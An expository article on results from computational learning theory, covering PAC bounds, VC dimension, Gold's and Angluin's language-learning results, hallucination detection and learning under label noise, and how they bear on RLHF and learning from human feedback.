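# Learning from noisy and human feedback: results from computational learning theory and their use in AI alignment

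## What a learning guarantee says, and the kinds of feedback

Computational learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies which rules a machine can learn from examples or answers, how many it needs, and how long the computation takes. Its best-known model goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which gave the learner two sources of information. One returned random examples of the target concept. The other, called ORACLE, answered whether an item the learner chose was an example. Valiant remarked that in a real system this oracle "may be a human expert" or a database of past observations.

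AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and the expert who gives the feedback is now usually a human. Developers align systems largely by training them on the judgments of people who write sample answers, choose the better of two outputs, or point out mistakes. These judgments cost money, and some are wrong. Learning theory has theorems about what a learner can learn from such feedback. Each theorem relies on assumptions about the source of the feedback, so how well it applies to a real system depends on how well those assumptions fit real people.

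### Rules, examples and error

Suppose a rater marks a chatbot's answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and a program, the learner, has to learn to do the same. Each answer is an instance, x. The rater follows some rule c, which gives every x the label 1 (acceptable) or 0 (unacceptable). The learner is not given c, but it starts with a concept class, a set of candidate rules assumed to contain c. The rule it outputs is its hypothesis, h.

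Each answer x is drawn at random from a distribution D, which the learner does not know either. Feedback formally comes from an oracle, which responds to the learner's requests by fixed rules. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) writes the simplest oracle as EX(c, D). On each request, this oracle draws an x from D and returns the pair (x, c(x)). The error of a hypothesis h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) for a new x drawn from D. A hypothesis can therefore have low error even if it is wrong about every answer of some rare kind.

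"Probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning turns this into a standard of success. A learner meets the standard for a concept class if, for any ε and δ above zero, there is a number m such that, whichever rule in the class is the true one and whatever D is, m independent examples are enough for its hypothesis to have error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such m is the sample complexity. Every learner needs ε because a finite sample will miss some fine detail of D, and δ because there is always a small chance of a freak sample, such as the same answer over and over. Skalse (2023) points out in *VC Theory Overview* that the learner never has to find c itself, because any h with low error is enough.

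### The bound for a finite class

If the class has N rules and every label is correct, then (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples suffice, where ln is the natural logarithm. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove this for a learner that outputs any rule agreeing with all the examples. At least one such rule exists, because the true one agrees. The learner can fail only if some bad rule, meaning one with error above ε, happens to fit the whole sample. The proof bounds the chance of that:

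1. A given bad rule gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so it gets all m of them right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm).
3. There are at most N bad rules. The chance that at least one of them fits everything is no more than the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most N e^(−εm).
4. Setting N e^(−εm) ≤ δ and solving for m gives m ≥ (1/ε) ln(N/δ).

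With N = 1,000,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, ln(N/δ) = ln(20,000,000) ≈ 16.81. Dividing by 0.05 gives 336.2, so 337 examples are enough to choose among a million rules. So few are enough because each bad rule has only about a 3 in 100 million chance of surviving 337 examples, and a million such chances add up to about 3%. The requirement grows slowly with the size of the class, so a trillion rules need only 613 examples. It grows faster with accuracy, since halving ε to 0.025 doubles the requirement for a million rules to 673.

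The argument assumes that every label is correct. A single wrong label can eliminate the true rule, so labels that are wrong at random require a different method. The argument also assumes that the true rule is in the class and that the learner's error is measured on the same distribution D that supplied the training examples. Diochnos describes this last assumption as usually crucial for rigorous results. It fails for a chatbot whose users start asking new kinds of questions after launch.

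### Infinite classes, and classes with no perfect rule

Many useful classes are infinite, such as all the straight lines that might separate two groups of points, and ln N is then infinite too. For these classes, the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces ln N. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but given three points, no interval can include the outer two without the middle one.

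When a class shatters a set, the labels of half the points carry no information about the labels of the other half. A learner therefore needs more examples when the class shatters larger sets, and no learner can succeed on a class that shatters sets of every size. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) shows that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d, the size of the largest set it shatters, is finite. Up to constant factors, the sample complexity then lies between (d + ln(1/δ))/ε and (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε.

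For neural networks, these formulas give far higher data requirements than are seen in practice. According to Skalse, this is because they cover the worst case: the network could express some function that would take that much data to learn, but such functions rarely come up. So a VC bound is not a reliable forecast of how much feedback a language model will need. The theorems are a better guide to which assumptions a method depends on and what goes wrong when they don't hold.

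One of those assumptions may fail, because a rater's marks may follow no rule in the class, or no rule at all if the rater judges the same answer differently on different days. The agnostic setting allows for this by requiring the learner only to come within ε of the lowest error that any rule in the class achieves. If the best rule in the class is wrong 30% of the time, a guarantee with ε = 0.05 allows an error rate of up to 35%. The agnostic setting also requires more data, because the learner can no longer discard a rule at its first mistake and has to estimate every rule's error rate. For a finite class, (2/ε²) ln(2N/δ) examples are enough, which is about 14,000 in the example above, compared with the earlier 337.

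### Data and computation

A learner may have all the examples it needs and still be unable to find the rule in any reasonable time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David illustrate this with the class of all C++ programs up to 1,000 bits long. The sample complexity is only about 1,000 divided by ε². But checking every program against the data means going through 2^1000 of them, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

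Cleverer search often helps, but not always. One exception is the class of rules over n yes-or-no features that accept an item if it passes at least one of three checklists. With n = 100 and ε and δ as before, 6,652 examples are enough by the finite-class bound. But Pitt and Valiant (1988), in *Computational limitations on learning from examples*, showed that no fast algorithm can reliably learn such rules and output its answer in the same three-checklist form, unless every problem in the class NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

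The learner can avoid this difficulty by giving up the three-checklist form and searching a larger class, in which the rule becomes one long checklist over (2n)³ = 8 million derived features. Fitting that checklist is quick, but the number of examples given by the same bound rises to about 176 million. If standard cryptography is secure, there are other classes for which no change of form helps. Valiant had already observed that a good cipher is a rule that is easy to compute but that nobody can work out from examples.

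### Learning online, and regret

In PAC learning the learner gets its examples first and is tested afterwards, while online learning mixes the two. In each round the learner sees an item, predicts its label, and is then told the correct label. An opponent may choose the items. If the true rule is one of N candidates, the learner can predict by majority vote among the rules that have made no mistake so far. Each mistake by the learner eliminates at least half of those rules, so it makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which is 19 for a million rules.

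If no rule is perfect, the learner is judged by its regret, which is its total mistakes minus those of the best single rule in hindsight. An opponent that can foresee the learner's predictions may make every one of them wrong, so the learner can do much better by randomising. It gives each rule a weight, shrinks the weight whenever the rule errs, and follows a rule drawn at random in proportion to the weights. With N rules, its expected regret over T rounds is at most √(2T ln N). For a million rules, that is about 526 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds, or 5.3%, and about 0.5% in a million rounds. The guarantee doesn't require a distribution D, but it only compares the learner with the best rule, so a learner with low regret may still make many mistakes if the best rule does.

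### Feedback as an oracle

So far the feedback has consisted of labels. Other kinds fit the same framework once we specify what the learner submits and what it receives in return.

| Feedback | What the learner submits | What the oracle returns |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Nothing; the items arrive at random | An item and its class |
| Answers to questions | An item of its own choosing | Whether the target rule accepts the item |
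| Comparisons | Two outputs, such as two replies to a prompt | Which of the two is better |
| Numerical rewards | One action or output | A score for it |
| Demonstrations | A situation or prompt | What a competent person would do or write |
| Written comments | One output | Text on what is wrong with it or how to improve it |

These kinds of feedback differ in how much a single response reveals. A label lets the learner check all N rules at once, which both the finite-class bound and the majority vote exploit. A numerical reward covers only the output the learner tried, so the learner must use some attempts to test alternatives. The kinds of feedback also differ in the human effort they require, since many people who could not write an ideal answer can still tell which of two answers is better.

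Any of these oracles may be faulty. Diochnos models the fault as part of the oracle and keeps the learning goal the same. The learner trains on corrupted examples, but its hypothesis must still have low error on correct ones.

### RLHF in three steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines demonstrations with comparisons to train a policy, which is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action or answer in each situation. A language model is a policy π(y | x), the probability of giving answer y to prompt x. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard pipeline.

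The first step uses demonstrations. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it to imitate answers that people wrote. The result is the starting model, π_ref.

In the second step people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. In one comparison from PRISM, a 2024 dataset, a user asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the second. From many such choices developers fit a reward model r(x, y), a function that scores outputs. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two answers A and B to one prompt,

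P(a person prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Write σ(z) for 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and let y⁺ be the preferred answer and y⁻ the other one. The fitted reward is the function r that maximises the average log-likelihood of the n recorded choices:

(1/n) Σᵢ ln σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

A choice to which the model gave 95% probability contributes −0.05 to the sum. The opposite choice would have contributed −3.05, so confident mistakes lower the sum much more. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, as Liu and colleagues note. The amount can even vary from prompt to prompt, because both answers in a pair share a prompt. The comparisons therefore show which answer to a prompt is better, but not whether either is good.

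The third step trains the policy to score well on the reward model while a KL penalty (short for Kullback-Leibler) holds it near the starting model. Averaged over prompts, the quantity to maximise is

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) ln(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

and the expectation is over answers y that the policy itself produces. The penalty is zero if the policy has not moved, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. Developers commonly use an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which approaches the maximum in small steps. The exact maximum has a simple form: π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ). Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. With τ = 1 the policy ends up giving the better-scored answer 73% of the time, and with τ = 0.1 more than 99.99% of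 the time. It does so whether the gap reflects a real preference or an error in the fit.

This last step also departs from the PAC guarantee's assumption that training and test examples come from the same distribution. The reward model learned from one collection of answers, but the policy produces different ones as it trains. The KL penalty limits this drift but doesn't eliminate it, so the failures of reward optimisation can still occur.

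During the third step the reward model replaces the person, so any mistake in the Bradley-Terry model of people can pass into the policy. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a single hidden reward lies behind all the choices, and that the chance of a slip depends only on the gap between the two options' rewards. It does not fit a rater who grows careless towards the end of a shift, or one who cannot tell a sound proof from a convincing fake. The clean oracle EX(c, D) is stricter still, because it never errs. Every guarantee about learning from people makes assumptions of this kind, usually in its definition of the oracle, so readers should check what each one assumes about the person who gives the feedback.

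## A truthful teacher: learning from answers and from negative examples

Even if everything a teacher says is true, the kind of feedback matters, because a learner that sees only correct examples may never find out that its hypothesis is too broad. E. Mark Gold proved this in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), a paper partly motivated by the question of how children learn to speak. In his model, the learner only has to settle eventually on exactly the right rule, and there is no distribution D or error rate ε.

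In this model, a language is any set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English. The teacher picks a target from a class of candidate languages and presents strings one at a time, and after each string the learner names a language. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) describes Gold's two kinds of presentation. A text presents every string in the target at least once, in any order, and no other strings. An informant presents all possible strings and labels each as inside or outside the target. The learner identifies the target in the limit if after some finite number of steps its guess is correct and never changes again, though it gets no signal when this happens. To identify a class, the learner must identify every language in it under every permitted order of presentation.

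### What positive examples cannot rule out

Let the strings be the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let the class contain every finite set of numbers plus one infinite set, the set of all numbers. A learner that always guesses the set of numbers it has seen so far will identify every finite set. A learner that always guesses "all numbers" will identify the infinite one. Gold proved that no learner can do both. Johnson (2004), in *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science*, presents the argument as a strategy for fooling any learner whatsoever:

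1. Show the number 1 over and over. This is a valid text for {1}, so a successful learner must at some point guess {1}.
2. When it does, bring in 2, and keep showing 1 and 2 until the learner guesses {1, 2}.
3. Go on like this, adding the next number each time the guess catches up.

If the learner gets stuck at some stage, it fails on the finite set shown at that stage. If it never gets stuck, the text contains every number, so the target is the set of all numbers, and the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

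The theorem covers many useful classes. The regular languages, which are those that a machine with finitely many states can recognise, include all the finite languages and many infinite ones, so no learner can identify the class from text. Johnson stresses that this does not depend on the complexity of any single language. A class with one member is trivial to learn however complex that member is, and so is an infinite class in which no two languages share a string. Classes like the regular languages are unlearnable because of how their members nest inside one another. A built-in preference for simpler or smaller hypotheses doesn't make such a class learnable, since the proof applies to every learner.

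In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes of languages can be learned from positive examples alone. Each language L in the class needs a "tell-tale", a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once the learner has seen T, it can guess L without risk of guessing too broadly. The sets {n, n+1, n+2, …} meet this condition, with {n} as the tell-tale, and the learner only has to guess the set that starts at the smallest number seen so far. In Gold's class the set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite T is itself a smaller member of the class.

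Johnson argues that Gold's theorem does not show that children are born with knowledge of grammar, although many cognitive scientists took it as evidence that they are. Gold's learner must succeed on every possible text and may take any finite time, whereas children learn from normal speech within a few years. The same caution applies to language models. For certain classes of languages, every learner fails on some text, but ordinary text may not be of that kind.

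### Adding negative examples

With an informant, the obstacle disappears for any countable class, meaning one whose languages can be listed as L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on. The learner always guesses the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far, a method Gold called identification by enumeration. To do this, it must be able to check whether a given string belongs to a given language on the list. Suppose the target first appears at position z. Each of the z − 1 languages before it differs from the target on at least one string. The informant must eventually present that string, and its label eliminates the earlier language. After finitely many steps, all z − 1 are eliminated and the learner settles on L_z, which no true label can eliminate.

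In Gold's example, the list might begin with the set of all numbers. If the target is {1, 2, 3}, the learner guesses "all numbers" until it sees a number labelled as outside the target, such as 4. A text never includes such labels because it contains only positive examples, which can eliminate hypotheses that are too narrow but not those that are too broad.

The learner changes its guess at most z − 1 times, but this can take arbitrarily long because the informant could repeat 1, 2 and 3 a billion times before mentioning 4. Like the finite-class bound, the method depends on every label being true.

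### Letting the learner ask

Gold's learner has to take whatever the teacher presents. In papers from 1987 and 1988, Angluin studied learners that ask questions. In a membership query, the learner submits a string and the teacher answers whether it belongs to the target, much like Valiant's ORACLE. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string on which the hypothesis and the target disagree.

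Suppose the target contains a single string, an unknown password of 20 binary digits. With membership queries alone, the learner may have to try all but one of the 1,048,576 possibilities. One equivalence query is enough, because the learner can propose that the target is empty, and the only possible counterexample is the password.

Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) uses both kinds of query to identify any regular language, meaning any language that a finite automaton can recognise. The automaton reads a string letter by letter, moving between states, and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state. L* works out the states by filling in a table. Each row stands for the beginning of a string, each column for an ending, and each entry records whether the combined string belongs to the target language. Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states, because there is an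 ending that produces a string in the language when added to one but not when added to the other. L* provisionally assumes that beginnings with identical rows lead to the same state.

In one example, the target language is all strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's. The learner starts with one column, for the empty ending, and asks whether the empty string, "a" and "b" are in the language. The answers are yes, no and yes. The row for "b" matches the row for the empty string, but the row for "a" is new, so "a" becomes a second state. The learner then asks about "aa" and "ab", the extensions of "a".

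| Beginning | In the target? | State |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Yes | Even |
| a | No | Odd |
| b | Yes | Even |
| aa | Yes | Even |
| ab | No | Odd |

Now every extension matches a known state, so the learner can build an automaton. It starts in the accepting state, the letter a switches between the two states, and the letter b leaves the state unchanged. The teacher confirms this hypothesis, so learning takes five membership queries and one equivalence query.

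Learning takes longer if the target is the set of strings whose number of a's is a multiple of three. The answers to the same five questions are then yes, no, yes, no and no, and the learner wrongly merges "a" and "aa" into one state. Its automaton accepts only strings with no a's. The teacher might return "aaa" as a counterexample. When the learner adds this string and its beginnings to the table, it finds that adding an a to "a" gives a string outside the target, while adding an a to "aa" gives one inside. It therefore adds a column for the ending "a", which separates the two and yields the correct three states, after 14 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries.

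Each counterexample adds at least one new state to the table, and the table cannot have more states than the smallest automaton for the target. If that automaton has n states, L* therefore needs at most n equivalence queries. With k letters in the alphabet and counterexamples of at most m letters, it needs at most (k + 1)(n + m(n − 1))n membership queries. For two letters, 100 states and counterexamples of up to 100 letters, this bound is 3 million. That is a lot of questions for a person, but a brute-force search through the possible automata would be infeasible.

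People can often answer a membership query, such as whether a particular reply is acceptable, but they can't check a hypothesis on infinitely many strings. Angluin showed that testing the hypothesis on random examples can replace that check. To test its i-th hypothesis, the learner draws (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) random labelled examples, rounded up. If the hypothesis misclassifies one, that example serves as the counterexample. Otherwise the learner stops. A hypothesis with error above ε passes the i-th test with probability at most δ/2^i, so the learner stops at such a hypothesis with probability at most δ overall. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first test takes 74 examples and the tenth takes 199.

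The guarantee weakens from exact identification to PAC learning, so the learner can still be wrong on rare strings. Membership queries remain essential. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that, if standard cryptography is secure, no fast algorithm can learn all regular languages from random labelled examples alone. The model also treats a wrong hypothesis as harmless, so it does not cover cases where a learner should ask a mentor before taking a dangerous action.

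### Generating without identifying

A language model learns first from a large body of text, which consists mostly of positive examples. A model can write in a language without identifying it, so Gold's theorem doesn't show that learning this way requires strong assumptions about the text. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's setting, in which an opponent chooses the order of the text, and changes only the goal. At each step the learner outputs a string, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every output is a string of the target language that it has not yet seen. Nobody tells it whether its outputs are valid. The candidate languages must all be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new strings.

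They proved that a single algorithm succeeds for every countable list of languages. One of their examples uses evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers, some with a first number and some extending forever in both directions. No learner can identify these from text. But after seeing 5 and 12, a learner can infer that 19, 26, 33 and so on belong to the target, whichever sequence it is.

In general the examples may not guarantee any new string, so the learner has to take a risk. The proof calls a language critical if it contains every string shown so far and lies inside every earlier language on the list that also contains them all. The argument then runs as follows:

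1. The target L_z eventually becomes critical and stays critical. If an earlier language does not contain all of L_z, then L_z has a string that it lacks, and the appearance of that string eliminates it.
2. Critical languages are nested, each one lying inside all the critical languages before it on the list.
3. At step t, the learner looks at the first t languages, takes the last critical one, and outputs an unseen string from it. Once t has reached z and L_z has become critical for good, this language is either L_z or a part of it, so the output is valid.

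The learner never finds out which language is the target. For a finite list of languages, Kleinberg and Mullainathan also show that the learner can generate correctly forever after seeing a fixed number of distinct examples, which depends only on the list. Identification has no such number, even with two candidates. If one is "all strings" and the other is "strings of even length", an opponent can show only strings of even length, which fit both candidates, for as long as it likes.

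The guarantee requires the output to be valid but not varied. If the target is the set of all strings, a learner that outputs only strings of even length satisfies it, as Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) point out in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. The algorithm in the proof has a similar weakness. It first produces invalid strings and then settles on an ever smaller part of the language, as Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) describe in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare the early phase to hallucination and the later one to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output. Later work found that generating with breadth is harder than plain generation, and in some versions as hard as identification. Plain generation is therefore easier than identification partly because the learner may ignore most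 of the language.

### Detecting hallucinations

The generation theorem guarantees that outputs will eventually be valid, but it gives no way to tell whether a particular model has reached that point. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked whether a detector could tell. They let K be the set of all true statements and G the set of everything a language model might output, so the model hallucinates if G includes anything outside K. The detector receives a text of K and can query whether particular statements are in G. After each example it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates, and it succeeds if its verdicts are always correct from some point on.

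Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector exists for a countable class exactly when some learner can identify the class from text. Given a learner, the detector takes the learner's current guess at K and searches a growing list of statements for one that the model outputs and the guess excludes. Conversely, given a detector, the learner runs it on each candidate language as though that language were a model's output. In the limit, this shows whether the candidate contains anything outside K, and the examples show whether it omits part of K. Eventually, the first candidate on the list to pass both tests is K.

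Gold's class again shows the difficulty. Suppose a model outputs every number. It hallucinates if K is a finite set, but not if K is the set of all numbers. An opponent can show 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, then show 2 until it reports another, and so on. If the reports ever stop, K may be the finite set of numbers shown so far, and the detector misses the hallucination. If the reports continue, the text lists every number, so K is the set of all numbers and the detector has raised infinitely many false alarms.

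Detection becomes possible for every countable class if an expert labels statements as true or false and every possible statement eventually appears. Whenever the expert labels a statement false, the detector checks whether the model outputs it and, if so, reports a hallucination. The detector never reports a model that has no false outputs, and it eventually reports any model that has them, because one of those outputs will appear with its label.

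Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for RLHF and other methods that use expert feedback. The theorem shows that labelled falsehoods can supply information that no quantity of true statements can. But the detector in the proof does not generalise. It never uses the list of candidate languages, and it catches a false output only after an expert has labelled that exact statement. The theorem puts no limit on how long this takes, and the paper leaves open how many negative examples and how much computation are needed.

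The labels must also be free of error. If the expert marks one true statement as false and the model outputs it, this detector will report a hallucination forever. It will never report one if the expert marks the model's only false output as true. Karbasi and colleagues leave noisy negative examples to future work. The comparisons usually collected for RLHF don't mark any answer as false. The theorem is therefore a good reason to collect explicit labels for false statements, but we can infer little from it about how well standard RLHF deals with hallucination.

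A weaker goal would allow a time bound. The paper suggests testing only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. One simple test is to draw answers from the model at random and have a reliable expert check each one. If at least 1 answer in 1,000 is false, then 2,995 independent draws will include a false one with probability at least 95%. The calculation is the same as in Angluin's replacement for equivalence queries, and both methods can miss rarer errors.

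### Several correct answers

A prompt such as "write a short poem about rain" has many acceptable answers, and a teacher who shows one of them reveals little about the rest. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies this problem in the online setting. In each round the learner receives a prompt and outputs one answer, which is a mistake if it is not in the set of acceptable answers. Each rule in the class assigns a set of answers to every prompt. The feedback is always truthful, but how much the learner gets differs across three feedback models.

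| Feedback model | What the learner sees after answering | Regret over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake-unknown | One acceptable answer | Can grow in proportion to T: at least T/9 for one class of three rules |
| Mistake-known | One acceptable answer, and whether its own answer was acceptable | At most of order √(d q T log T) |
| Set-valued | All the acceptable answers | At most of order √(d T log T), and at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 for the same three rules |

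Here q is the number of possible answers, and d is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on a deterministic learner when some rule in the class is exactly right. The value of d can depend on the feedback model, but for N rules it is at most log₂ N, the same limit as for the majority vote with single labels. The large differences appear only when no rule is perfect.

The class behind the T/9 result has one prompt, three possible answers, and three rules, each of which accepts two of the answers. The opponent knows the learning algorithm, so it can work out which answer the learner will give most often on average. Suppose this is answer 3. The learner then gives it in at least a third of the rounds on average. In each round the opponent picks the answer it will show from the three with equal probability. If it draws 3, only 3 is acceptable. Otherwise both 1 and 2 are. The learner sees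 only these random draws, so it cannot discover the pattern. Over 9,000 rounds it makes at least 4,000 mistakes on average. The rule that accepts 1 and 2 is wrong only when the opponent draws 3, which happens about 3,000 times, so the regret is at least 1,000. If the learner also found out whether its own answers were acceptable, it would soon notice that answer 3 usually fails.

Pour and colleagues connect the mistake-unknown model to training on demonstrations, and the mistake-known model to users who say whether a reply was acceptable. On that reading, people should judge the model's own answers as well as write good ones for it to imitate. But the bound for mistake-known feedback is of little use for free-form text, because it exceeds T unless there are more rounds than possible answers. Set-valued feedback avoids the dependence on q, but raters can't list every acceptable answer to an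 open-ended request, such as one for a poem about rain.

In the definition of regret, a rule counts as wrong unless it names the set of acceptable answers exactly, while the learner needs only one acceptable answer. Pour and colleagues reject a looser definition, which would count a rule as right whenever all of its answers are acceptable, because an opponent could then force a regret of T/2 in the mistake-unknown model with just two rules, one that always answers 1 and one that always answers 2. The opponent secretly makes one of these answers acceptable in every round but always shows the learner some other acceptable answer. However, the stricter definition can make a poor learner look good. If no rule ever names the exact set, even the best rule is wrong in every round, so a learner that never gives an acceptable answer has a regret of zero.

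## Labels that are wrong at random

Most of the learners described so far can fail if the teacher makes a single mistake. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, asked what a learner can do if the teacher is sometimes wrong. Their example is a customs officer who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers' luggage. Occasionally a search misses hidden contraband, or finds contraband that somebody else put in an innocent traveller's bag.

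In their model, called random classification noise, the oracle draws an item x from D as before and then flips its label with probability η, independently of everything else. The noise rate η must be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information.

### Why random flips keep the ranking of hypotheses

Suppose a hypothesis has true error e, meaning its error on correct labels. It disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the label is correct and the hypothesis is wrong, which has probability (1 − η)e, or the label is flipped and the hypothesis is right, which has probability η(1 − e). Adding the two gives

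measured disagreement = (1 − η)e + η(1 − e) = η + (1 − 2η)e.

With η = 0.2, a perfect hypothesis disagrees with 20% of the labels, one with 5% error disagrees with 23%, and one with 30% error disagrees with 38%. The noise raises these rates and brings them closer together but leaves their order unchanged. The learner can therefore pick the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest labels, just as it would without noise. This works even if no hypothesis in the class is perfect.

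The squeezing costs data. A hypothesis with error ε scores only (1 − 2η)ε worse than the true rule, so the learner has to estimate every score to within half of that gap. For a class of N rules that contains the true one, Angluin and Laird showed that

m ≥ (2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)) · ln(2N/δ)

examples are enough. A learner that knows only an upper bound on η can use the bound in its place.

Philip Laird later found a sharper bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The improvement comes from looking only at disputed items, those on which a bad hypothesis and the true rule differ. All other items affect both scores equally. On a disputed item, the label sides with the bad hypothesis with probability η, and the bad hypothesis can win only if at least half of the disputed labels side with it. For a hypothesis with error ε or more, a standard tail bound puts the chance of this at no more than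 (1 − ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))^m. Summing over N rules, as in the finite-class bound, gives

m ≥ ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

The table applies both formulas to the earlier example of a million rules, with ε and δ at 0.05.

| Noise rate η | Gap in measured disagreement between the true rule and a rule with 5% error | Examples, Angluin and Laird's bound | Examples, counting disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
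| 0 | 5 points | 14,004 | 337 |
| 0.2 | 3 points | 38,899 | 1,682 |
| 0.4 | 1 point | 350,088 | 16,642 |

Without noise, the second formula equals the finite-class bound. As η approaches one half, the formula's denominator approaches ε(1 − 2η)²/2, so the factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² remains, as it does for infinite classes. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, about d/(εΔ²) examples are enough for a class of VC dimension d at noise rate ½ − Δ, up to logarithmic factors.

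The learner does not need to know the noise rate η in advance. The true rule is expected to disagree with a share η of the labels, and every other rule with more, so the lowest disagreement rate in the class is an estimate of η. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts with an upper bound of 1/4 on η, then raises it to 3/8, then 7/16, halving the distance to one half and drawing a larger sample each time. It stops once some rule's disagreement rate is clearly below the current bound. But this relies on the true rule being in the class. If the best rule disagrees with 26% of the labels, the learner cannot tell from disagreement rates whether that rule is correct and the raters are wrong 26% of the time, or the rule has a true error of 10% and the raters are wrong 20% of the time.

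### Learning from statistics

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take far too long. Angluin and Laird proved that the problem is NP-hard even when each rule is just a list of requirements and an item is acceptable if it meets all of them. They also showed how to avoid this difficulty by testing each possible requirement separately.

If a requirement is on the true checklist, every example that fails it is unacceptable. Any of these examples labeled "acceptable" must have had its label flipped, so the share labeled "acceptable" is about η. If the requirement is not on the checklist and 30% of the examples that fail it are actually acceptable, the share is η + (1 − 2η) × 0.3, or 38% at η = 0.2. The learner keeps the requirements whose share is close to η and ignores those that items almost never fail. The resulting checklist has low true error, which is all the learner needs.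 It may not have the fewest disagreements with the labels, so the method does not solve the NP-hard problem.

The method works because it uses only averages over many examples. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries*, turned this idea into a general model. Instead of seeing individual examples, the learner submits statistical queries, each consisting of a yes-or-no property of a labelled example and a tolerance α. The oracle returns the probability, to within α, that a random, correctly labelled example has the property. For an efficient learner, the number of queries, the time to check each property and 1/α must all be bounded by polynomials in the size of the problem and in 1/ε.

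Kearns proved that any class that is efficiently learnable in this way is also efficiently learnable from examples with random classification noise, at any rate below one half. The proof shows how to answer each query from noisy data. Suppose the property is "the answer is over 500 words long and acceptable". For short answers the label makes no difference, since the property is false either way. For long answers, flipping the label flips the property, so the earlier identity applies:

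measured share = η + (1 − 2η) × true share.

If 38% of the long answers carry the label "acceptable" and η = 0.2, the share that are truly acceptable is (0.38 − 0.2)/0.6 = 30%. If 40% of all answers are long, the reply to the query is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. Dividing by 1 − 2η magnifies any sampling error, so the number of examples needed again grows with 1/(1 − 2η)². If the learner does not know η, it can run the procedure for closely spaced guesses of η and keep the hypothesis that agrees best with fresh noisy examples.

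This result made noise tolerance much easier to prove. According to Kearns, almost every class then known to be efficiently learnable from clean examples could also be learned from statistical queries, though some algorithms needed substantial changes.

Kearns also allowed the noise rate to vary. An opponent fixes a rate for each position in the sequence of examples before anyone draws the items, and only the average rate has to stay below one half. A class that is efficiently learnable under constant noise is still efficiently learnable here, because the learner can shuffle its examples. A rater who labels carelessly for the last hour of every shift therefore does no special harm, as long as that hour does not coincide with a particular kind of item.

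### Parity functions

Parity functions are an important class that cannot be learned from statistical queries. Each item is a string of n bits, and a parity function labels it 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset are 1. Parity functions are easy to learn from clean labels. Adding two items bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives an item whose label is the sum of their labels, so the learner can find the hidden subset by solving a system of linear equations.

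Statistical queries reveal almost nothing about the subset. Kearns showed that for uniformly random items and a random parity target, the true answer to any fixed query has a variance of at most 1/2^(n+2). With n = 100, the answer typically differs from its average by less than one part in a thousand trillion, so the oracle can return that average for nearly every target and stay within its tolerance. Even at a tolerance of one in a million, each query rules out fewer than one in a billion billion of the candidates. The resulting lower bound on the number of queries does not depend on any unproven assumption about computation.

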